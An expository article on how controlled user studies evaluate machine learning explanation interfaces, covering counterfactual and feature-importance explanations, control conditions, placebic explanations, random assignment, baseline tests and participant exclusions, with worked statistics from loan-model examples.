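# Controlled user studies of explanation interfaces for machine learning

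## What an explanation interface is and why it is tested on people

An explanation interface is the part of a machine learning system that shows people why a model gave an output. It can be a chart beside a prediction, a sentence in a refusal letter, or a dialogue in which the user asks follow-up questions. Researchers build these interfaces because many models are too complex for even the engineers who trained them to follow from input to output. To check whether the interfaces work, researchers run controlled user studies, in which they give participants different versions of an interface and measure how well participants understand the model with each one.

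Many of these experiments concern classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes, usually by computing a score for each case and comparing it with a threshold. A bank's loan model is a common example. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified loan model whose input features are age, yearly income and current account balance. The model rejects a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and she wants to know why.

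### Three explanations of one refusal

A feature-importance chart gives each input feature a number for how far it pushed the score up or down. SHAP, a widely used method, computes these numbers so that they add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the model's average score. Suppose the average is 0.60, the bank approves anyone at 0.50 or above, and this applicant gets 0.35. The chart might then show −0.22 for her balance, −0.05 for her income and +0.02 for her age. She can see that her balance lowered her score the most, but the chart doesn't show how much more money she would need to be approved.

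A counterfactual explanation fills that gap by showing which small change to the input would have changed the model's output. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the bank suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. The idea came into machine learning largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They define such an explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so if a higher income would also have got her the loan, somebody has to choose which one she sees.

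Example-based explanations show the user other cases. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a loan experiment with 288 people, some of whom saw the three past applications most similar to the current one, with the model's decision on each. The 32-year-old might see two people with balances near $4,000 whom the model refused and one with $15,000 whom it approved, and would have to work out the pattern herself. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) classes counterfactuals as example-based too, since a counterfactual is also an applicant, though a hypothetical one. Experimenters usually treat the two as separate types, because only the counterfactual shows what would have to change.

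Producing an explanation and presenting it are separate tasks. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) traces this division to DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose explainable AI programme treated the explanation algorithm and the user interface as two stages of design. The same SHAP values can appear as coloured bars, a ranked list or a sentence. An experiment on an interface tests both stages at once, so if users do badly with a table of counterfactuals, the problem may be the counterfactuals or the table.

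Even a correct explanation can leave a reader with a false belief. Günther and colleagues imagine that the applicant raises her income to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34 with the extra $10,000. She assumes that the suggested balance will still be enough when she is two years older and earns more, and that saving more than the suggested amount can't hurt. Both assumptions may be wrong. In a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees, the boundary between approval and refusal can be so irregular that a further increase leads to another refusal. The bank's statement would still be a true counterfactual of the original decision.

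### Why computed scores cannot settle the matter

A user study addresses the causal question of whether the same kind of people would understand the model better with this interface than with another. Surveying satisfied users is not enough to answer this, because they might have understood the model just as well without the explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three kinds, which researchers still use:

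- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. For the loan model, a developer might count how many features a counterfactual changes, or compute how far it lies from the original application.
- Human-grounded evaluation puts real people on a simplified task. Volunteers with no banking experience might study some explained decisions and then predict what the model will decide about invented applicants.
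- Application-grounded evaluation puts the intended users on the real task, such as loan officers who work through actual applications with the interface in front of them.

The evaluations further down this list are more realistic and more expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the claim to the evaluation. For example, a claim about loan officers needs evidence from loan officers or from a closely related task. They consider computed measures most appropriate once experiments on people have validated the class of models or the property in question. Few developers wait for that validation. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) cite a figure that only about one paper in five tests its explanations on users.

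In recent validation attempts, computed measures have matched people's judgments poorly. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) computed seven standard metrics for each of 85 counterfactual explanations and had 167 people rate the explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all the explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating, at r = 0.307 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Raters also liked counterfactuals with few changes for a model that classifies mushrooms, but tended to prefer richer ones for a model that predicts obesity levels. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, and people can rate an explanation highly without learning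 anything from it.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, came closer to measuring understanding itself. They simulated a classifier that sorted curves by whether one stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, and they used highlighting to show which stretch drove each decision. Because they had written the rule, they could set the share of the highlighting that fell in the right place to exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Each of 200 participants worked at one of these levels, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 more. The four groups averaged 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 percent correct, respectively, where guessing would give 50 percent.

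Correctness mattered, but unevenly. Between 70 and 55 percent correctness, the researchers could rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more, so a developer who improved a method from 55 to 70 percent would raise the metric but hardly help users. Full correctness did not guarantee understanding, since 28 of the 51 people shown perfect highlighting got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right. The task was artificial by design, and other kinds of explanation may behave differently, but the result shows that scoring an explanation cannot replace testing whether people understand it.

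### The parts of an experiment

Suppose the bank wants to know whether counterfactual explanations help people understand its loan model. A researcher recruits 80 volunteers. Forty study a set of past decisions with a counterfactual beside each one, and the other forty study the same decisions with no explanation. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions for 20 new applicants.

Each version of the interface is a condition. The version without explanations is the control condition, the baseline for judging the other. The outcome measure is what the researcher records to compare them, here the number of correct predictions out of 20. Random assignment means chance decides which condition each participant gets. If the volunteers chose for themselves, those who enjoy puzzles might pick the counterfactuals and score higher for that reason alone. Chance can still produce unequal groups, but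 it does not favour either condition, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large an accidental difference is likely to be.

This is a between-subjects design, in which each participant uses one condition and the researcher compares separate groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses every condition, and the researcher compares the same person's results across conditions. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) reports a within-subjects study in which every participant judged short and more elaborate explanations across 32 loan scenarios. Papers do not always label their designs correctly. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) call their experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* within-subjects, but their comparison of explanations is between-subjects because they randomly assigned each of their 236 participants to one of four explanation groups.

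Now suppose that the people who saw counterfactuals average 14 correct predictions and the control group averages 12. Whether two extra answers is a lot depends on how much individuals differ. The standard deviation measures that spread, roughly as the typical distance between one person's score and the group's mean. Say it is 4 in both groups. Cohen's d, a common effect size, divides the difference between the means by the standard deviation within groups:

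d = (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5

So the average participant with counterfactuals scored half a standard deviation above the average participant without them.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. In this example it is about 0.03. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below a threshold they set beforehand, most often 0.05. People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 97 percent chance that the explanations work.

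A confidence interval is more informative because it is in the units of the outcome measure. The 95 percent interval here runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 correct answers. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The explanations probably help, but the benefit could be close to zero or close to four more correct answers out of 20.

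Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. If counterfactual explanations really do lead to two more correct answers, an experiment with forty people per group will detect the difference only about 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of experiments would find no significant difference, and a careless reader would conclude that the explanations have no effect.

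In the study by Baer and colleagues, for example, participants shown highlighting that was 70 percent correct scored 14.6 percentage points lower than those shown fully correct highlighting (Cohen's d = 0.76), with a confidence interval for the loss of 7.0 to 22.2 points. At 85 percent correctness, the loss was 6.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues rightly call this second comparison inconclusive, since the data are consistent with both a substantial loss and no loss.

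### Understanding, trust, satisfaction and good decisions

Experimenters usually record more than one outcome. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies and sorts their measures into trust, understanding, usability (which includes satisfaction) and the joint performance of people and AI. It separates self-reported understanding, which is how well participants say they understand the model, from objective understanding, which is their score on questions about the model that have correct answers, like the 20 predictions above.

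Researchers usually collect self-reports with Likert items, which are statements that participants rate on a five- or seven-point scale. One item from Cau and Spano reads "The AI explanation provided was easy to understand", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

People can believe they understand an AI system and still do poorly when tested on it. Baer and colleagues found that 37 percent of participants who saw the least correct highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although that group as a whole barely beat guessing. The researchers used five items adapted from a questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations. Participants who gave a favorable answer to one item tended to do so on the others, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83, but their answers were only weakly related to their test scores, with correlations of no more than 0.24 when averaged across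 conditions.

An explanation can also change how much people trust a model without changing how well they understand it. Röber and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model, and showed some of them counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. When these participants had full information about a house, they let the AI make the estimate significantly more often than the control group did. They were no better, however, at predicting the AI's estimates. Röber and colleagues still conclude that the ranges improved understanding, because this group's own price estimates were closer to the true prices. But participants could see the AI's prediction when they made those estimates, and people who move their estimates towards a good prediction will do better whether or not they understand the model.

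Decision accuracy raises the same difficulty. Cau and Spano asked participants to accept or reject eight loan requests and counted a decision as correct when it matched the true outcome in the data. Their model was right on five of the eight, so anyone who always copied it would have scored five without understanding anything, and scoring higher depended on spotting its mistakes. Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart, but those who saw counterfactuals seemed to decide somewhat better. The evidence for that benefit is weak. The planned analysis gave a p-value of 0.0149, above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses, and a clearer effect appeared only in analyses they added afterwards.

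## Comparing separate groups: control conditions and random assignment

The loan experiment in the previous section compared two groups, one with counterfactuals and one without. Such an experiment requires many decisions, any of which can change what the result means. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a between-subjects laboratory study in enough detail to follow those decisions in order. The study tested whether people understand a model better when they control how the interface generates its explanations.

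### An experiment from hypothesis to analysis

Kölmel and colleagues predicted that non-experts would show the highest objective understanding, self-reported understanding, confidence and satisfaction when the software varied the settings for them, because they would see varied explanations without having to operate any controls. They expected workload to be highest when users operated the controls themselves. Designers often make the broader assumption that interactive explanations teach more than static ones.

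All three conditions used the same browser application. A participant picked one of ten data points from a menu, clicked a button and received ten counterfactuals for it, and could repeat this as often as they liked. Five sliders, one for each input feature, set how the application searched for counterfactuals. A high setting made a feature less likely to change, and the lowest setting ruled out any change to it. The conditions differed in who set the sliders:

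- In the fixed condition, every slider stayed at its neutral position.
- In the system-randomised condition, the software chose new positions at random for each request, with a 15 percent chance of excluding each feature. Participants could see the positions but not alter them.
- In the user-controlled condition, participants moved the sliders themselves.

The model was a random forest trained on invented data. Its features were named only with letters, so nobody could answer from what they already knew about loans or house prices. Features A, B and C determined the outcome, F. Features D and E were related to each other but had no influence on F.

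The researchers recruited students of technical subjects and paid them €12 for about an hour. The final sample had 64 people with an average age of 23, and 30 of them studied computer science. Most knew something about AI but little or nothing about explanation methods. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a condition before the tutorial, because the tutorial had to cover the controls in that condition. They then excluded six people who got any question wrong on a short comprehension check. Everyone else explored the application for 30 minutes, trying to work out how the features were related, and then filled in a questionnaire.

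The questionnaire tested objective understanding by asking participants to mark which features influenced the outcome, predict the model's decision for new data points, and choose the change most likely to reverse a decision. The maximum score was ten points. If each of the five input features counted for one point, as the maximum implies, guessing would earn about four and a half. The published averages for two of the question types seem to be swapped, because one is 2.45 correct answers out of two, but this does not affect the total. Participants also rated their own understanding, their confidence in their answer about the features, and their satisfaction with the explanations, and they rated their frustration and mental demand on a NASA workload questionnaire. The application logged what they did.

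Kölmel and colleagues mostly used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the group means differ more than expected from the spread within the groups. When the means did, they used a follow-up test to look for the pairs of conditions that differed.

| Average per participant | Fixed | System-randomised | User-controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 | No significant difference |
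| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 | Fixed higher than user-controlled |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 | No significant difference |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 | User-controlled higher than both others |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 | Fixed lower than both others |
| Data points selected plus sets generated | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 | User-controlled higher than fixed |
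| Data points selected per set generated | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.64 | Significant overall |
| Seconds per data point | 64.71 | 114.09 | 51.79 | Significant overall |
| Share of features excluded | – | 0.14 | 0.33 | Significant |

The interface changed what participants did. Those who set their own sliders explored the most and excluded features about twice as often as the software did. Kölmel and colleagues think they did this to simplify the task. Participants with randomised sliders stayed longest on each data point and generated the most sets for it, perhaps because they were looking for a logic behind the random settings. This extra activity did not measurably improve objective understanding, and the data supported none of the four predictions in favour of the system-randomised condition.

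The prediction about workload was better supported, since the difference in frustration is far too large for chance to be a likely cause. The finding on self-reported understanding is less certain because its p-value is about 0.04, it was one of thirteen outcome tests at the 0.05 threshold, and nobody had predicted it. Kölmel and colleagues connect it with the illusion of explanatory depth, a tendency to overestimate how well one understands complex systems, which may be stronger in people who have seen less of the system. Frustration is a simpler explanation, since people who have struggled with a tool for half an hour may rate their understanding lower regardless of what they have learned.

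### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Participants in the fixed condition scored 0.30 points higher on objective understanding than those in the user-controlled condition. To see how precise that figure is, one needs the standard deviations, which were 1.36 and 1.66, and the group sizes. Kölmel and colleagues do not state the sizes, but their averages fit groups of 22, 21 and 21. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if other samples of students took part, is then

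√(1.36²/22 + 1.66²/21) ≈ 0.46

and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

0.30 ± 2.02 × 0.46, or about −0.6 to +1.2 points.

So the data are compatible with anything from a 1.2-point lead for the fixed interface, a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, to a 0.6-point lead for user control. Kölmel and colleagues conclude that more control is not enough to produce more insight. The interval does make a big benefit from the sliders unlikely, but a modest benefit, no effect, and substantial harm all remain possible.

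To argue for equality, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. With a margin of one point out of ten, this study would fail the test, because the data do not rule out a lead of more than one point for the fixed interface. The scores were also fairly high in every group. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that their model was simple compared with real ones, which may have left little room for the sliders to help.

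### Matching the information in each condition

Interactive explanations improved understanding in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019), but people who can adjust an explanation often see more of the model's behaviour than people who can't. If they then score higher, the cause may be the ability to adjust the explanation or the additional information. To separate these effects, Kölmel and colleagues aimed for informational parity, which means giving every condition access to the same information. They let all participants generate as many sets of counterfactuals as they wished from the same ten data points.

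The system-randomised and user-controlled conditions match quite closely, since both groups saw counterfactuals produced under many different settings. The fixed condition is a weaker match. A set generated with feature A excluded shows whether the other features can reverse the decision without it. Participants in the fixed condition might come across such a set by luck, but they couldn't ask for one. They also saw fewer sets overall. The averages in the table imply roughly 30 per person, compared with more than 70 in each of the other conditions.

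The comparison between system-randomised and user-controlled sliders is therefore the better test of control itself. The averages were 7.67 and 7.43, and the same calculation gives an interval of about −0.8 to +1.3 points for the difference, which is no more conclusive. A stricter design, which psychologists call a yoked control, would show each participant in one group the exact counterfactuals that a partner in the other group had generated. The groups would then differ only in whether participants chose the settings themselves.

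Researchers need to give each group the same information when they want to know why an interface works, but doing so can be undesirable when they want to know which interface works better. For example, a bank choosing between a static page and an interactive one wants to know which leaves customers better informed. If the interactive page works because it reveals more, that is a good reason to build it, and an experiment that equalises the information would hide the benefit.

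### Choosing a control condition

Kölmel and colleagues used a static explanation as their baseline. Every participant got counterfactuals, so the study can't show whether counterfactuals are better than no explanation. Testing that requires a condition in which people see the model's decisions without explanations.

A no-explanation control makes results hard to interpret because it differs from the explanation interface in many ways at once. People with explanations have more to read, spend more time on each case and may feel that someone has made an effort for them. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied software that uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next in a search for good ones. The software was explained through pictures, rules or ordinary language. Participants trusted it significantly more with an explanation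 than without one, but trust did not differ significantly by format among the 213 people in the three groups. This result is consistent with the content of the explanations helping, but also with any explanation at all raising trust, and a no-explanation control cannot distinguish between the two.

Some questions also make no sense to people who have seen no explanation, so the control group can't provide a baseline for them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared five conditions and, for this reason, left one question out of the condition that showed only the AI's answer.

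Comparing each explanation group with a no-explanation control does not test whether the explanation groups differ from each other. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, people whose counterfactuals gave ranges of values relied on the AI significantly more than the control group did. People whose counterfactuals gave single values also relied on it more than the control group, but not significantly. These two results don't establish that ranges work better than single values, because one effect can fall just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. To support that claim, researchers have to compare the two explanation groups directly.

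### Explanations without content

A placebic explanation works like the sugar pill in a drug trial. It looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. The bank's version might read, "We refused your application because it did not meet the criteria for approval." If people do as well with this sentence as with a counterfactual, the content of the counterfactual is not helping them.

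The idea comes from a social psychology experiment in which Ellen Langer and her colleagues had a researcher ask people queuing for a library copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if given no reason, and 94 percent agreed if told that the researcher was in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed if told only that the researcher had to make copies, a reason that gave them no new information.

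In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the design to software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. They randomly assigned participants, ten per group, to receive no explanation, placebic explanations or real ones. One placebic explanation read "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The matching real explanation was that the algorithm used the details to work out calorie and nutrient needs.

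Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had placebic explanations and all ten who had real ones. More people felt that they understood how the algorithm processed the data with placebic explanations (eight) than with real ones (six) or none (two). The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although participants knew that the mother disliked salad. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody without explanations did.

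Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group, so they were right to describe these answers without testing them. A difference of zero out of ten versus four out of ten has a p-value of about 0.09. They recommended that later studies use a placebic baseline so that researchers can attribute an effect to an explanation's content.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) followed the recommendation and added a test of performance. Online workers solved chess puzzles involving two tactics, the fork and the pin. During up to ten practice puzzles, a software assistant suggested a better move whenever a participant made a mistake. One group got only the suggestion. A second group also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group got the suggestion with what the researchers called an actionable explanation, for instance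 that the move attacked the king and rook at once with a pawn. All participants then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

The final survey had 29 respondents in the group without explanations, 32 in the placebic group and 35 in the actionable group. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly on satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504), satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.851) or the power of the explanations to help them (p = 0.213). The placebic group was no more satisfied than the group without explanations, although the researchers had expected it to be, based on earlier work such as that of Eiband and colleagues.

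Performance differed somewhat between conditions. The researchers gave each puzzle a higher score for fewer moves and less time. In the practice section, the average score was 0.119 without explanations, 0.130 with placebic explanations and 0.126 with actionable ones. The placebic group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations. In the test, the average was 0.110 without explanations, 0.102 with placebic explanations and 0.129 with actionable ones. The actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than the group without explanations.

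The study's main conclusion would therefore have depended on the choice of control. The actionable explanations taught people something when compared with placebic explanations, but the comparison with no explanation is inconclusive. The placebic group scored lowest in the test, so part of the advantage over that group could come from harm done by the placebic explanations. An experiment that includes both controls lets readers see this.

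In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers, Shymanski, Brue and Sen, repeated the comparison with 189 people, 63 per group. Participants chose the best age for invented people to claim their American state pension. In the test, the average error was 2.87 years without explanations, 3.05 with placebic explanations and 2.52 with actionable ones. The actionable group again made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025), but its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = 0.073). It did earn larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups.

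This time the researchers also ran equivalence tests. Satisfaction with the assistant was equivalent in the placebic and actionable groups, within a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). The researchers could not show equivalence for satisfaction with the practice or for the perceived power of the explanations, although neither difference was significant. People who performed better tended to rate the practice section higher, so some of the reported satisfaction probably reflected how well people thought they had done.

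Both experiments support using a placebic control to check satisfaction ratings. They provide less evidence about explanation algorithms, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and used them to teach chess tactics and pension rules.

A good placebic explanation is also hard to write. If it is shorter or duller than the real one, the conditions differ in more than content. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Quality Without Usefulness* by reusing real explanations from other cases, so that the style and length matched. Their judges were language models, so the results are not evidence about human readers, but researchers could use the method with people. One drawback is that an explanation of someone else's loan refusal may be false for this applicant. Shymanski and colleagues regard false explanations as a separate category and generally unsuitable as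 a baseline. A reader misled by a false explanation will do worse than one who learned nothing, which would make the real explanation look more helpful than it is.

### What random assignment guarantees

Even a well-designed control condition is of little use if the people in it differ systematically from those in the other conditions. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting medical trials, the main purpose of random assignment is to prevent this selection bias, even on characteristics nobody has measured.

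The guarantee concerns the procedure, and the groups in any one experiment can still differ. Suppose 30 people take part in the loan experiment, 10 of them experts in machine learning, and chance divides the 30 into two groups of 15. The number of ways to get exactly k experts in the first group is the number of ways to choose k of the 10 experts times the number of ways to choose the other 15 − k members from the 20 non-experts. Dividing by the number of ways to choose any 15 people from 30 gives the probability:

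P(k) = C(10, k) × C(20, 15 − k) / C(30, 15)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| How the experts divide | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 30.0% |
| 6 and 4 | 45.5% |
| 7 and 3, or more unequal | 24.5% |

So in about one experiment in four, one group gets at least seven of the ten experts. If experts answer four more of the 20 questions correctly than other people, a group with seven experts starts with an average lead of just over one question. This lead, which has nothing to do with the interface, is half the benefit attributed to counterfactuals in the earlier loan example.

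The confidence interval already accounts for chance imbalances like this, which is one reason intervals from small studies are so wide. Large imbalances also become rarer as samples grow. With 300 people, 100 of them experts, random assignment would almost never split the experts 70 to 30.

### Blocked and stratified assignment

Researchers can limit the imbalance in advance. The simplest form of random assignment, equivalent to tossing a coin for each person, can leave even the group sizes unequal. With 30 people, one group will have 20 or more members about 10 percent of the time.

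Blocked assignment keeps group sizes close. For an experiment with three conditions, a researcher might use blocks of six, each containing every condition twice in random order. The groups are then equal after every sixth participant. But the end of a block becomes predictable. *Randomization in substance abuse clinical trials* gives the example of a block that has so far run 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, so the sixth person must get condition 3. An experimenter who knows this could, even without meaning to, schedule a promising student to get that condition. Randomly varying the block size and keeping the assignment list from whoever recruits participants both make this harder.

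Blocking alone does not ensure that experts are split evenly between groups. To do that, researchers use stratified assignment, in which they sort participants by a characteristic they have already measured and run a separate blocked list for each category. In the example, the ten experts would have one list and the other twenty people another. With blocks of two, five experts would always go to each group, and chance would still decide which ones. Kölmel and colleagues could have used separate lists for computer science students, who made up nearly half of their sample, and everyone else.

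According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, restrictions of this kind may be useful in trials with fewer than about 200 participants, which covers most laboratory studies of explanation interfaces. But a small sample can support only one or two characteristics. Three yes-or-no characteristics make eight categories, so 30 people would average fewer than four per category. Many blocks would then remain incomplete, which can produce a sizeable overall imbalance, according to *Selecting a randomization method for a multi-center clinical trial* (2024). A researcher who wants to balance more characteristics can use minimisation, which places each new participant in the group where they would most reduce the imbalance, usually with some element of chance. Researchers can also adjust for a characteristic in the analysis, such as a score on a test before the experiment, if they choose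 it in advance.

### Why a test of baseline differences settles nothing

Many researchers check whether random assignment "worked" by comparing the groups afterwards on characteristics such as age and experience. If no difference is significant, they call the groups comparable. Kölmel and colleagues tested for differences in prior knowledge of AI (p = 0.755) and of explanation methods (p = 0.941). The practice is also common in medicine. De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2025), in *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy*, found such tests in 48.3 percent of 2,453 trials in anaesthesiology and pain medicine.

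Testing whether randomly assigned groups differ significantly at baseline doesn't make sense. A p-value helps researchers judge whether chance alone could have produced a difference, and after random assignment they already know that chance produced any baseline difference. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* (2026) quotes the statistician Douglas Altman, who called the procedure "clearly absurd" in 1985.

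The test also doesn't show whether an imbalance matters, which is what people want to learn from it. In the example with 30 people, a 7 to 3 split of the experts gives a p-value of 0.245. This matches the earlier 24.5 percent because both are the probability that random assignment produces a split at least that uneven. A researcher would report no significant difference, although one group has a lead of a full question. Even an 8 to 2 split is not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.0502). In a very large sample, however, a trivial difference in age can be significant.

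Researchers sometimes make the mistake of judging whether randomisation worked by testing for baseline differences between groups. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization* (2021) quotes one team that took a low p-value for age as a sign that randomisation had not fully succeeded, and another that took the similarity of its groups as strong evidence that it had. Even with proper random assignment, about one baseline test in twenty is significant. De Cassai and colleagues counted only 424 significant results among 11,516 tests, or 3.7 percent, and suspect that some researchers leave significant results out of their reports.

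Readers need to know the size of each difference. If a table lists seven experts in one group and three in the other, they can judge how much of the result this could explain. Extreme imbalances can still point to a broken procedure or fraud, and De Cassai and colleagues accept baseline tests as an internal check for these problems. CONSORT's guide advises against using these tests to choose which variables to adjust for.

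### Excluding people after assignment

Random assignment protects a comparison only if the groups stay as they were assigned. Kölmel and colleagues assigned students to conditions and then removed the six who failed the comprehension check. The check had three or four questions, depending on the condition, because it covered the functions of the interface each student was about to use.

A single mistake led to exclusion, so a longer check removes more people. If each question has a 3 percent chance of a wrong answer, three questions exclude 8.7 percent of participants and four exclude 11.5 percent. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, because participants with working sliders had more to understand. A group with a harder check loses more of its weaker members, so those who remain look better than the full group that was randomly assigned.

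Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the general problem with an imaginary class that encourages pupils to vote. Suppose researchers look only at pupils who have little interest in politics after the class. Those who took the class remained uninterested despite it, while those who did not take it include many who would have become interested if they had. The uninterested pupils who did not take the class may well vote more than those who did, making the class seem harmful. Montgomery and colleagues show that the resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size. They found that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals had selected or adjusted on something measured after the treatment began, and about a quarter had dropped participants or data on such grounds.

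The exclusions probably did little harm to the study by Kölmel and colleagues. The final groups are almost equal in size, which suggests that the exclusions were spread fairly evenly or that new participants replaced those who were excluded. But if three of the six excluded participants came from the user-controlled condition and one from the fixed condition, and each would have scored 5 out of 10, including them would widen the gap in objective understanding from 0.30 to about 0.48 points. Without exclusion figures for each condition, readers can't tell how much the exclusions changed the result.

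The effect can be much larger. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (2020), the right answers to two check questions depended on the condition. The check removed far more people than the researchers expected and left 209 spread very unevenly over six conditions. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues discarded attempts that participants did not finish, that took more than five minutes or that contained more than ten mistakes. This cut the test data from 371 attempts by 97 people to 208 attempts by 70 people. The score also measured speed and mistakes, so the filter selected attempts by their outcome. If an explanation helped a weak player finish a puzzle slowly, the low score would have counted in the group's average, whereas without that help the attempt would have been discarded.

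Researchers check whether participants paid attention because those who did not have not really received the explanation, and *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025) notes that they pull the estimated effect towards zero. But Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) warn in *A note on dropping experimental subjects who fail a manipulation check* that dropping these participants after assignment can cause serious bias.

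The simplest remedy is to run the check before assignment and ask everyone the same questions. Kölmel and colleagues could have asked students at that stage what a counterfactual is. They could ask about the sliders only after students knew their condition, but they could have let those who got a slider question wrong repeat the tutorial and try again.

When researchers can't avoid exclusions, they can report them for each condition and repeat the analysis with everyone included. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) describes an experiment that excluded 22 of 240 participants, 12 for failing an attention check and 10 for finishing in under eight minutes. The researchers also ran their main comparison on all 160 people with results in the two groups being compared, so readers could see whether the exclusions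 made a difference.

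## Measuring understanding: test questions and Likert ratings

Random assignment makes groups comparable, but researchers still have to choose how to measure understanding. Test scores and participants' Likert ratings of their own understanding often disagree, so a study's conclusion can depend on which measure the researchers chose.

### Four kinds of test question

Most objective tests ask people to do one or more of four things. For the bank's loan model, the questions might read as follows:

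- Predict the model's output on a new case: "An applicant is 45, earns $38,000 a year and has $9,000 in her account. Will the model approve her?"
- Say which change would reverse an output: "The model refused a 29-year-old who earns $41,000 and has $3,000 in his account. Which is more likely to get him approved, $5,000 more income or $5,000 more in his account?"
- Name the features that matter: "Which of these affect the model's decisions: age, income, account balance, marital status?"
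- Find an error: "A colleague thinks that the model favours high balances, favours high incomes and ignores age. Which part is wrong?"

A participant can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, someone can name the balance as the most important feature without knowing whether $9,000 is enough. A correct prediction can also come from a wrong idea of the model, so *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of evaluation methods by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, recommends that participants explain each prediction and rate their confidence in it. The review calls error-finding the "glitch detector" task and notes that researchers have to build in the errors beforehand.

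The choice of cases affects the score too. If the model approves 70 percent of the applicants in a prediction test, a participant who always answers "approve" will get 70 percent right. Using equal numbers of approvals and refusals removes that advantage. Prior beliefs are harder to deal with, because most people would guess that a higher balance helps even if the explanation had taught them nothing.

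### Questions that every group can answer

To show that an explanation improves understanding, researchers need to ask the same questions of people who have not seen it. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, could not do this. They wanted to explain the occasional large errors of a model that forecasts monthly sales for a Dutch retailer's stores. For each bad forecast, their method, MC-BRP, produced a table of the five most important features. It gave the store's value for each feature, the range that would have led to a reasonable forecast, and whether predicted sales rise or fall with the feature. In one example, a store had advertising costs of about 18,000, while the reasonable range was roughly 8,300 to 15,300.

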